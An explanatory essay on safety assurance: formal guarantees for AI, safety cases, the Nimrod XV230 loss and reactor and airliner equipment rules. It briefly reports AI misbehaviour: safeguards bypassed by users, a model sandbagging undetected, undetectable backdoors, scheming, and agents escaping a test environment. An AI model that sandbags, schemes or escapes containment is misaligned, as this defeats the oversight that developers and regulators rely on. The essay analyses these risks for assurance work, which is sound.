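When someone is trying to make a system fail, a low failure rate on random inputs no longer implies a low risk of harm. If one input in a billion causes a failure, random testing will probably never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

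Sampling is least reliable when a system behaves differently under test. If the tasks were independent, OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks would estimate the rate at which its monitors flagged Astra to within 0.6 percentage points. But it could not show whether Astra would behave the same way outside the simulation, and Astra can underperform undetected when told to. A developer can also give a model a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger. A safety case that relies on sampling has to rule out each of these possibilities with other evidence or list it as an assurance deficit.

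### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone will never be enough for the most dangerous AI systems. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee, and call the methods that could produce one Guaranteed Safe AI. A guarantee has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
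- **A verifier** shows that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is correct.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens DNA sequences for danger. The world model would describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease, and the specification would limit the risk of harm. The verifier would have to confirm that a sequence met that limit before a laboratory could make it.

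The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from Level 0, where there is none, through simulators that nobody can interpret and models that human experts have fully audited, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. Specifications range from none at Level 0 to everything that people might want at Level 7. The verifier has the longest scale:

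| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Improvised tests, then a standard set of tests |
| 3–5 | Randomised tests, then automated searches for failures, which at Level 5 also use the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever |
| 8 | A formula for how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
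| 9 | An upper limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be correct, or a proof that failure is impossible |
| 10 | A result as strong as Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only Levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Statistical model checking falls somewhere near Level 8. It gives a definite bound after a limited number of runs, but at 95% confidence the bound can be wrong one time in twenty, which rules out Level 9.

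A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another, as Dalrymple and colleagues show with a simple formula. If the world model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan of *n* steps that the verifier has proved safe will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For *ε* = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is only 37%. Guaranteeing 99% would require an *ε* of no more than about 0.00001, and evidence for that figure. Even with a perfect proof, the guarantee therefore depends on an estimate of the model's error, which is subject to the same problems as any other estimate.

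Developers can reduce this dependence in two ways. They can use a cautious model that allows for every plausible behaviour instead of predicting the most likely one. For ACAS Xu, this would mean proving that the drone avoids any intruder, however the intruder turns, but the drone might then have to keep an impractical distance. They can also monitor the system in use and switch to a simple backup controller as soon as observations no longer match the model. The system needs a backup because it can't always stop safely, for example if it is driving a car on a motorway.

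The paper's best argument is that engineering has made this kind of progress before. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. A guarantee would also be politically useful, because regulators could dispute its assumptions in public and rival countries could check each other's proofs without having to trust each other.

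### The critics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it showed only that the program was free of certain internal errors. The verification did not cover the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

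Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary world models. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. To predict precisely how a new virus affects people, scientists might have to simulate trillions of cells for years.

This is convincing about the most ambitious proposals, but Dickson sometimes argues as if Dalrymple and colleagues accepted only certainty, when their definition also allows an upper limit on the probability of harm. A commenter on Dickson's post objects that many of the proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would need a list of forbidden sequences rather than a simulated human body, though it would not protect against a pathogen missing from the list.

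Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complaint about complexity by arguing that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument has two weaknesses. A safety proof has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs to predict only one that does. An AI system could also have an excellent model of the world that no human could read or audit.

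In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software with random inputs, says that even a small language model has far too many parameters to verify. He thinks Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because the developer still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. But stating the assumptions explicitly is useful for that work too, because critics need to see an assumption before they can challenge it.

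Young makes a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. But Katz and colleagues proved that their own verification problem was NP-complete in the same paper in which they solved it for most of the ACAS Xu checks. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it is a reason to doubt that proofs will scale to large systems, but it does not rule out proofs about systems that engineers have designed to be easy to verify.

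### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, was the programme's first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the early 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build an international consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs before they take effect.

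The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses. In June, ARIA invited bids for a single organisation to lead the AI research, with a budget of £18 million.

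ARIA cancelled that competition in the autumn, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA spent the £18 million on the tools instead.

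ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing ones could finish, and moved the money to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, which turned out to be false. A gatekeeper for one system offers little protection if attackers can use another system that has none. Nora Ammann became director and Dalrymple an adviser.

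In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. By December ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in 2027.

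ARIA has therefore adopted a fallback. It first wanted to verify what powerful AI does, but now mainly wants to use AI to verify software that other AI systems might attack. This change is weak evidence about whether gatekeepers can work, because ARIA made it before testing one on a frontier model. It did so because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, not because the mathematics had failed.

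### Whether AI-written proofs bring the preferred standard back

For decades the main obstacle to verified software was the labor it required. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann says that experts needed about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. Yet the results were good, and expert attackers failed to break into a helicopter whose flight-control software had been built with similar methods.

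AI is now removing this obstacle. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote code with a valid proof for 27% to 82% of them, depending on the proof language, and models have improved a lot since. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

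Unlike every other kind of evidence about AI, these proofs don't require anyone to trust their author, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm that a proof is valid even if the AI system that wrote it was careless or dishonest. The value of a test result, by contrast, depends on how well the tests were chosen.

A dishonest system could still exploit a weak specification. The team proved that compressing and then decompressing a file with zlib always returns the original, but a program that did not compress files at all would also satisfy that property. As AI takes over the proofs, people will need to spend their time checking that the specifications describe what they want. Even a good specification leaves out the hardware, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of their chips.

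For ordinary software with a clear purpose, then, the preferred standard is becoming achievable again. This includes some of the software that keeps AI systems under control, such as the kind of test environment that failed to contain OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Engineers could specify that such an environment must never send data to an address outside an approved list, and AI could help prove that it meets this specification, although the proof would not help if somebody put the wrong address on the list.

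Frontier models themselves have vastly more parameters than the ACAS Xu networks, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide a mathematical definition of "harmful advice". Developers will have to rely on sampling, together with monitoring and restrictions on what the models can do. A regulator that accepts test results for a containment system today could reasonably set a date after which it will require a proof, but it could not yet do so for the model inside, because nobody has written a specification that the model could be proved to meet.

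## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case with missing evidence

When engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they have to argue that it is, using a safety case that combines tests, analysis and experience. Some evidence is always missing, and a good safety case shows what is missing and why the system is acceptable without it. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, did neither. When the manufacturer handed over its part of the work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still open. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) signed off the work, and two years later one of those hazards destroyed an aircraft and killed all 14 people on board.

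### The loss of XV230

Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air. The fire broke out in a compartment that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the fuselage, leaked into the compartment and ignited on a hot-air duct.

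The duct dated from about 1969 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989, so the danger had probably existed for some 17 years. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that every part may have been working as designed. If so, an inspection for broken parts would not have found the danger. Somebody had to work out that fuel from a valve could reach a duct in the next compartment, and the safety case was the best opportunity to do so.

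### How the safety case passed

Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for every British military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and an MOD project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticises all three parties.

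BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct, was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team later assessed the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

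Leaving a hazard open for a while can be reasonable. If the MOD had known about H73, it could have banned air-to-air refuelling, or kept the duct switched off in flight, until somebody finished the analysis. Either would have been a fallback with a compensating measure. Instead, the Nimrods flew as if the analysis were complete.

Parts of the safety case were also wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority describes:

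| What the safety case claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

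Most of the missing evidence could have been obtained. The ground crew could have said whether the compartment had a fire suppression system, and the aircrew knew when the duct was on. But Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the fleet's base helped write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the fleet had carried the permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time and had flown more intensively since the late 1990s. A duct had also ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call".

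After the review, BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to follow some of its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009).

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change their purpose and have the armed forces and their regulator write them instead of contractors, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short document covering its whole life, backed by a single list of risks. He proposed calling this a "Risk Case", because the name "safety case" implies from the start that the aircraft is safe. He would define it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP".

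He also recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and the government agreed to create one, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The new name for the safety case did not last. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205*, the current rule, still requires a "safety case" and makes the people responsible for operating the aircraft answerable for it. Haddon-Cave had suggested that the regulator own the safety case. The current arrangement seems better, because a regulator that owns a safety case is badly placed to challenge it.

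The reforms did not fully solve the problem. The authority later recognised that safety cases were too often just collections of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim of safety. Its audits found that people did not understand well how to develop and use a good safety case.

### Assurance deficits and confidence arguments

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, points out that an assurance deficit matters because the missing evidence might be unfavourable. For instance, if nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, the claim that it always returns an answer may be false. A reviewer can therefore use a list of deficits to decide where to look for problems.

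Engineers can hide these gaps without meaning to, because they usually mix two arguments in one document. The safety argument sets out how the design controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the safety argument, for example that the tests covered the right conditions. If the document includes everything that might be relevant to safety, it grows very long, and readers overlook the weak steps.

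Hawkins and colleagues propose writing the two arguments separately and linking them wherever the reader has to take part of the safety argument on trust, whether it is a step in the reasoning, an assumption about how people will use the system, or a piece of evidence. At each link, the author has to give reasons for believing that part, list the deficits, and explain why the remaining ones are acceptable.

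Their example is an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument relies on the design documents, which a faulty word processor could have corrupted. They accept this deficit because nobody has reported such a fault, and because tests of the pump itself would reveal a mismatch. The missing evidence is therefore unlikely to reveal a problem, and the rest of the safety case would still hold if it did. The Nimrod team could not have made either claim about H73, because fuel leaks were common and the compartment had no other protection against fire.

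Nobody can close every gap, since there is always another test to run. Hawkins and colleagues therefore apply an idea similar to ALARP to doubt. The effort spent on a deficit should reflect its risk, which depends on how likely the claim is to be false and how much that would weaken the safety argument. An engineer may stop when further evidence would remove too little doubt to justify the effort.

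This is sensible, but it relies on an estimate that is easy to get wrong. The people who estimate the risk of a deficit often want to finish the job, and they know least about what they haven't studied. According to Army Technology, the leader of the MOD's project team said the explosion risk had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher. A higher grade would have required further action.

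### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a stricter approach. They ask for a plain-language explanation of why a system has the properties claimed for it, followed by a systematic search for defeaters, which are doubts or objections that could undermine a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence. For the Nimrod, one defeater would have been "What if fuel reaches the duct in flight?"

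*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the method assesses confidence in a claim by considering the support for it, the objections to it and the doubts that remain. The method also allows a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Some objections turn out to be mistaken, and others lead the engineers to change the system or the argument. If a doubt remains, somebody has to assess its risk, tell the decision-makers about the risk and get them to accept it. The goal is that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion.

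This method would have made it hard to conceal how many hazards were left open on the Nimrod. It does not guarantee that anyone will think of the right objection, but the MOD's list of hazards already included the fatal one.

### One deficit and three ways to handle it

Suppose a company claims that its insulin pump will not give a dangerous overdose in everyday use. Its evidence is 50,000 test doses without an error. But it ran all the tests at room temperature, and some patients live in places where it is often above 35°C. This is an assurance deficit, and the company has three main options:

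- It can collect more evidence by repeating the tests in a heated chamber, which would cost £60,000.
- It can make a narrower claim and sell the pump only for use below 35°C.
- It can add a compensating measure, such as a sensor that sounds an alarm and stops the pump above 35°C.

A narrower claim works only if people follow the restriction, and a patient can't always avoid a heatwave. The Nimrod safety case relied on such a restriction when it treated the duct as hot only during engine start, although crews used the duct throughout the flight. If the sensor stops the pump, the patient may get too little insulin, and the company would have to add that hazard to its safety case.

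Suppose the company estimates a 2% chance that heat causes overdoses, and values the resulting harm at £10 million. The expected loss from the deficit is then £200,000, so the £60,000 test is worthwhile. If the sensor would remove nine-tenths of that risk, the remaining expected loss would be £20,000, and the test would cost three times its benefit. The company might then reasonably leave the deficit open, provided it recorded the decision and the estimates behind it. If the chance were 20% instead of 2%, the test would be worthwhile even with the sensor.

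### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers took up safety cases in earnest in 2024. Clymer and colleagues described four types of argument that year:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if somebody wanted it to.
- Control: the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but will behave well even without those safeguards.
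- Deference: AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

As models improve, the inability argument is the first that developers can no longer use, and they have to fall back on the others, which require evidence that is harder to get. OpenAI could not claim that Astra was incapable of serious cyberattacks, so it relied on monitoring and tests of the model's behavior.

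The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have published outlines that developers can adapt, including one for control and one for inability in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity outline starts from the claim that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides this into the claims that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

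In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that the outline supports the second claim with test results but no argument for why those results are enough. Their broader complaint is that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building the model. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and tests only confirm this. An AI safety case should therefore also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data.

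In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence the cybersecurity outline could justify. They took a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 70%. A safety case with 100 such parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

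They doubt that anyone can reach such figures for claims about what attackers will do. A second, separate argument for the same conclusion would help. If two arguments each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be only 4%. But separate arguments can share a mistake, just as separately written programs can.

The paper also proposes getting the probabilities from a panel of language models, which would make the process easier to repeat. That would not make the answers more accurate, since the models could all be wrong in the same way. The paper reports that working out the numbers was useful mainly because it improved the safety case.

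### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation. Google DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model did not have what it needed.

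Six outsiders spent about four person-months examining this argument with Assurance 2.0. They published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the company for publishing it and for being unusually explicit about its reasoning, but they found important gaps:

- Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
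- The safety case covered "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- It did not specify which tools, memory or safeguards counted as part of the system.
- Google DeepMind listed some defeaters itself, but did not estimate their risks or explain why they were acceptable.

The most important gap concerned the claim that the model would need exceptional stealth, which assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found an analogy supporting this assumption but little evidence, and they gave two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error.

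The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike example is persuasive. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident, so it does not show that a saboteur would have succeeded. Still, if ordinary checks missed a disastrous mistake, they could also miss a deliberate change that looked like a mistake.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. The model might have underperformed on purpose, and the tests covered a narrow range of situations. The reviewers also wanted evidence about how Google DeepMind had developed the model and managed safety as an organisation. Regulators of aircraft software, by contrast, have plenty of evidence about process but cannot test for the required failure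 rate.

Two facts make the verdict less damning. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. Bloomfield was also one of the reviewers, so the team was not neutral about Assurance 2.0. But anyone can confirm that a term is undefined or a premise lacks evidence, whatever they think of the method.

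### Advocacy and independent challenge

People who write safety cases usually know what conclusion they are supposed to reach. Haddon-Cave complained that in military safety cases they set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He recommended an article by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, which describes the "apologetic safety case", written after the design is final to make the best of whatever evidence exists. By then, fixing a serious problem would require an expensive redesign, so the writer has a strong reason to explain the problem away.

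AI developers have the same incentive when a model is ready for release and competitors are close behind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice. To counter it, he proposes that safety case authors look for ways the system may be unsafe.

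Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can correct the bias, but reviewers can do so only if they have the time, skill and motivation to find fault. The Nimrod's independent adviser, QinetiQ, made no difference because it did not read the reports or clarify its role. The Google DeepMind reviewers did have the time, skill and motivation. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, and each first read the safety case and noted concerns independently, which makes groupthink less likely.

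Even so, their review could not have affected the original decision. It appeared in April 2026, about ten months after Google DeepMind published its technical summary of the model, and the reviewers had no power to delay anything. Their only contact with the company was a clarification at the start and a chance for it to comment on the draft. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage, and OpenAI's training guidelines require a dissenting report from inside the company. A reviewer with both METR's independence and the veto of OpenAI's senior staff would be a much stronger check than either.

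Greenblatt is right that a safety case without such a check can do harm, because it lends authority to an untested conclusion. But collecting evidence without writing down an argument would not remove the bias. A developer would still have to decide that the evidence was good enough, and could do so without giving reasons. The outside reviewers could challenge Google DeepMind's premise about human oversight because the company had stated it. If the company had published only its test results, it could have relied on the same premise without anyone noticing.

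## Reactors and airliners: running with safety equipment out of service

The Nimrods kept flying with hazards that nobody had finished assessing. Airliners and nuclear reactors also run with known gaps in their protection, but the operator usually has a fixed time to close each gap before it must ground the aircraft or shut down the reactor. These time limits work well for equipment that breaks. American regulators set none for fire protection at reactors, and some temporary precautions there lasted for years.

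### Minimum equipment lists

An airliner has so many parts that one of them is often broken. Cancelling the flight every time would do little for safety, because designers duplicate most of the important equipment. Airlines therefore use a minimum equipment list, which states what may be out of service when an aircraft departs, and on what conditions. Safety equipment that is not on the list has to work. The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and the regulator approves it after considering what would happen if something else failed during the flight. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser.

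The conditions compensate for the equipment that is out of service. For example, a thrust reverser directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If one fails, mechanics typically lock it shut so that it can't open in flight, and the pilots leave it out when they calculate how much runway they need. The captain can still refuse to fly.

Every item has a repair category, which sets the expiry date:

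| Category | Time allowed for repair | Can an American airline extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | No |
| B | 3 days | Yes |
| C | 10 days | Yes |
| D | 120 days | No |

Bentley (2017) explains that the day of discovery does not count, so an airline that finds a Category B fault on Monday morning has until midnight on Thursday. Category D is mostly for optional equipment. These times are all maximums. Under NCAA's *Aviation Safety Inspector Guide* (2023), the Nigerian regulator's handbook, airlines must repair a fault as soon as possible even if the list allows several days.

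An American airline can extend the deadline for a Category B or C repair only if the FAA has authorised it to grant its own extensions, and it must tell the agency within 24 hours. European rules permit one extension for Categories B, C and D, no longer than the original period and only when events outside the airline's control prevented the repair. With an extension, the Monday fault could wait until midnight on Sunday. The regulator hears about every extension and can withdraw an airline's permission to grant them.

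The lists' main weakness is that they mostly deal with faults one at a time. In August 2008, mechanics in Madrid found that a temperature probe on a Spanair jet was heating up on the ground, which it should do only in flight. They disconnected the heater, as the list allowed. The pilots then forgot to extend the flaps, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died in the crash. Investigators thought that one faulty relay might have caused both the overheating and the alarm's failure, but they could not confirm it. If it did, the mechanics had followed the list correctly but dealt only with a symptom.

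### Completion times at reactors

A US reactor's licence specifies which safety equipment must work while the reactor is running. For each kind of failure, it also sets a completion time, which is how long the operator has to restore the equipment before having to start shutting down the reactor. Most American reactors are pressurised-water reactors, which typically have two emergency cooling trains (separate sets of pumps, pipes and valves), each able to cool the core after a pipe breaks. If one train fails, the usual completion time is 72 hours.

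Suppose a pump in one train fails at 8 a.m. on Monday:

- Until 8 a.m. on Thursday, the reactor may keep running while mechanics repair the pump.
- If they haven't finished by then, the operator must stop the chain reaction by 2 p.m.
- By 8 p.m. the operator must also have cooled the reactor to a temperature at which the licence no longer requires both trains.

If the other train fails on Tuesday and leaves too little cooling, the operator no longer has the 72 hours. It must start preparing to shut down within an hour and stop the chain reaction within seven. To get more time, it would normally have to persuade the NRC to amend the licence or to hold off enforcing the limit briefly.

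Some invented figures show why three days may be acceptable and a year would not be. Suppose a serious pipe break happens once in 1,000 years, and each train fails one time in 100, independently of the other. With both trains available, a break with no cooling happens once in 10 million years. With one train, it happens once in 100,000 years. Three days with one train therefore add about as much risk as ten months of normal running, and a year would add about as much as a century. Shutting down at once would avoid this risk but create others, because it disturbs a stable plant and relies on some of the same equipment.

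### Risk-informed completion times

A fixed completion time is the same whether everything else in the plant works or several other things are broken. Many operators can now calculate a time that accounts for what else is broken. According to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, this method allows them to extend certain completion times to as much as 30 days, based on the state of the plant and a real-time calculation of risk.

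The usual limit is an added core damage probability of 1 in 100,000 for each extension. That is a tenth of what the working target behind the NRC's nuclear safety goals would allow in a year. Dividing 0.00001 by the extra yearly risk gives the permitted time in years:

| Extra risk of core damage while the equipment is out | Calculated time | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 365 days | 30 days |
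| 1 in 10,000 a year | 37 days | 30 days |
| 1 in 5,000 a year | 18 days | 18 days |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 3.7 days | 3.7 days |

The broken cooling train in the example belongs in the top row, so the operator could take 30 days to repair it instead of three. If a backup generator then failed and raised the extra risk to 1 in 5,000 a year, the operator would have to recalculate the deadline and finish sooner.

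The operator cannot use the method to keep running after losing both trains. It may also have to take precautions during an extension, such as keeping maintenance crews away from the train that still works. But the NRC approves only the method, and the plant's own staff do each calculation. If their risk model omits something, such as a fuel tank that two generators share, they will calculate too long an extension. The 30-day cap is valuable because it applies even when the model is wrong.

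By September 2025 operators had applied to use the method at 71 reactors, and the NRC had approved 65 of the applications. NEI Magazine's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors that the agency oversees, so operators of roughly two-thirds of them can now extend some deadlines themselves. The licences still contain the fixed times, and the extensions also expire.

### Browns Ferry and the 1980 fire rules

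On 22 March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to a seal around electrical cables. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, the fire burned for almost seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The operators could not monitor the plant normally and had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down. A second set of safety equipment adds little protection if a single fire can burn the cables to both sets.

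Until then, nuclear plants had followed much the same fire rules as coal plants. In 1980 the NRC issued stricter ones, known as Appendix R. A reactor already operating before 1979 had to protect one set of the cables and equipment needed for a safe shutdown, in one of three ways:

- keep it more than 20 feet from the other set, with nothing flammable in between, and install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or a similar system;
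- put it behind a barrier that can withstand a fire for three hours;
- enclose it in a barrier that can withstand a fire for one hour, and install detectors and automatic suppression as well.

If a plant could do none of these, it needed a separate means of shutting down. Newer reactors had similar conditions in their licences.

Many older plants were hard to adapt because their cables were already in place. The NRC granted exemptions to operators that showed they could protect the reactor equally well another way. It had granted more than 900 by 2001, according to *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That was about nine for each of the 104 reactors then running.

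Many of these exemptions replaced a barrier with a "manual action", in which a worker leaves the control room during a fire to turn a valve or stop a pump by hand. One site relied on 584 manual actions, and staff at another would have had to complete more than 20 within 25 minutes. People working under that pressure are unlikely to always be as dependable as a wall. NRC officials told GAO that they preferred barriers because barriers were more reliable.

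### Failed barriers and fire watches

Where cables ran close together, the cheapest solution was often to wrap one set in fireproof material. Many plants used a wrap called Thermo-Lag, which had passed its manufacturer's tests but failed new ones in the late 1980s. In 1992 the NRC's inspector general found that the agency and the plants had relied on test results that later turned out to be falsified.

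The NRC took longer to deal with Hemyc, another common wrap. It called its 1993 small-scale tests inconclusive, although the inspector general later said that Hemyc had failed them. Full-scale testing began in 2001. In one test the outer covering shrank and opened the joints, which could have let the fire reach the cables. In April 2005, 12 years after the first warning, the NRC told the plants still relying on Hemyc that it did not last an hour.

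The usual response to a bad barrier was a fire watch. Employees either stayed in one place to look for signs of fire or patrolled the area, often once an hour. Plants could start a fire watch without asking the NRC first if their approved fire programme allowed it. The watch was sensible as an emergency measure because it took effect immediately and the reactor could keep running while its operator found a better barrier.

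An hourly patrol is a weak substitute for a one-hour fire barrier. If a fire starts at a random moment and nothing else detects it, it burns for 30 minutes on average before the patrol arrives, and someone still has to put it out. Detectors and sprinklers make up for much of this weakness, but the barrier was meant to work in addition to them.

### The GAO's findings in 2008

The NRC expected plants to make repairs promptly, but it never defined how long a fire watch could last. The GAO visited ten of the country's 65 nuclear sites and found that staff at one reactor had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in the fire barriers.

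The NRC also did not know how many such cases there were. It had no central record of fire watches or manual actions, and had stopped tracking exemptions in 2001. Some operators said that inspectors had approved manual actions verbally but never in writing. Inspectors at each plant knew which temporary measures were in use there, but headquarters rarely reviewed that information.

Short circuits were a further problem because they can make pumps and valves start or stop by themselves during a fire. Plants had planned for one such malfunction at a time. The NRC suspended enforcement in 1998 while it was unsettled whether that was enough. Industry tests in 2001 showed that several malfunctions could happen almost at once, but the suspension was still in force seven years later.

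The NRC's best defence was the safety record. Between 1995 and 2007, operators reported 125 fires at 54 sites. They classified 13 as alerts, the most serious category that any of the fires reached, and the NRC said that none of the 125 had threatened a safe shutdown. No other fire since Browns Ferry had done so either. This is good evidence that serious fires are rare and that the layers of protection work well together. It is weaker evidence that the fire watches work, because most of the fires happened outside the areas important for shutdown or while the reactor was already off.

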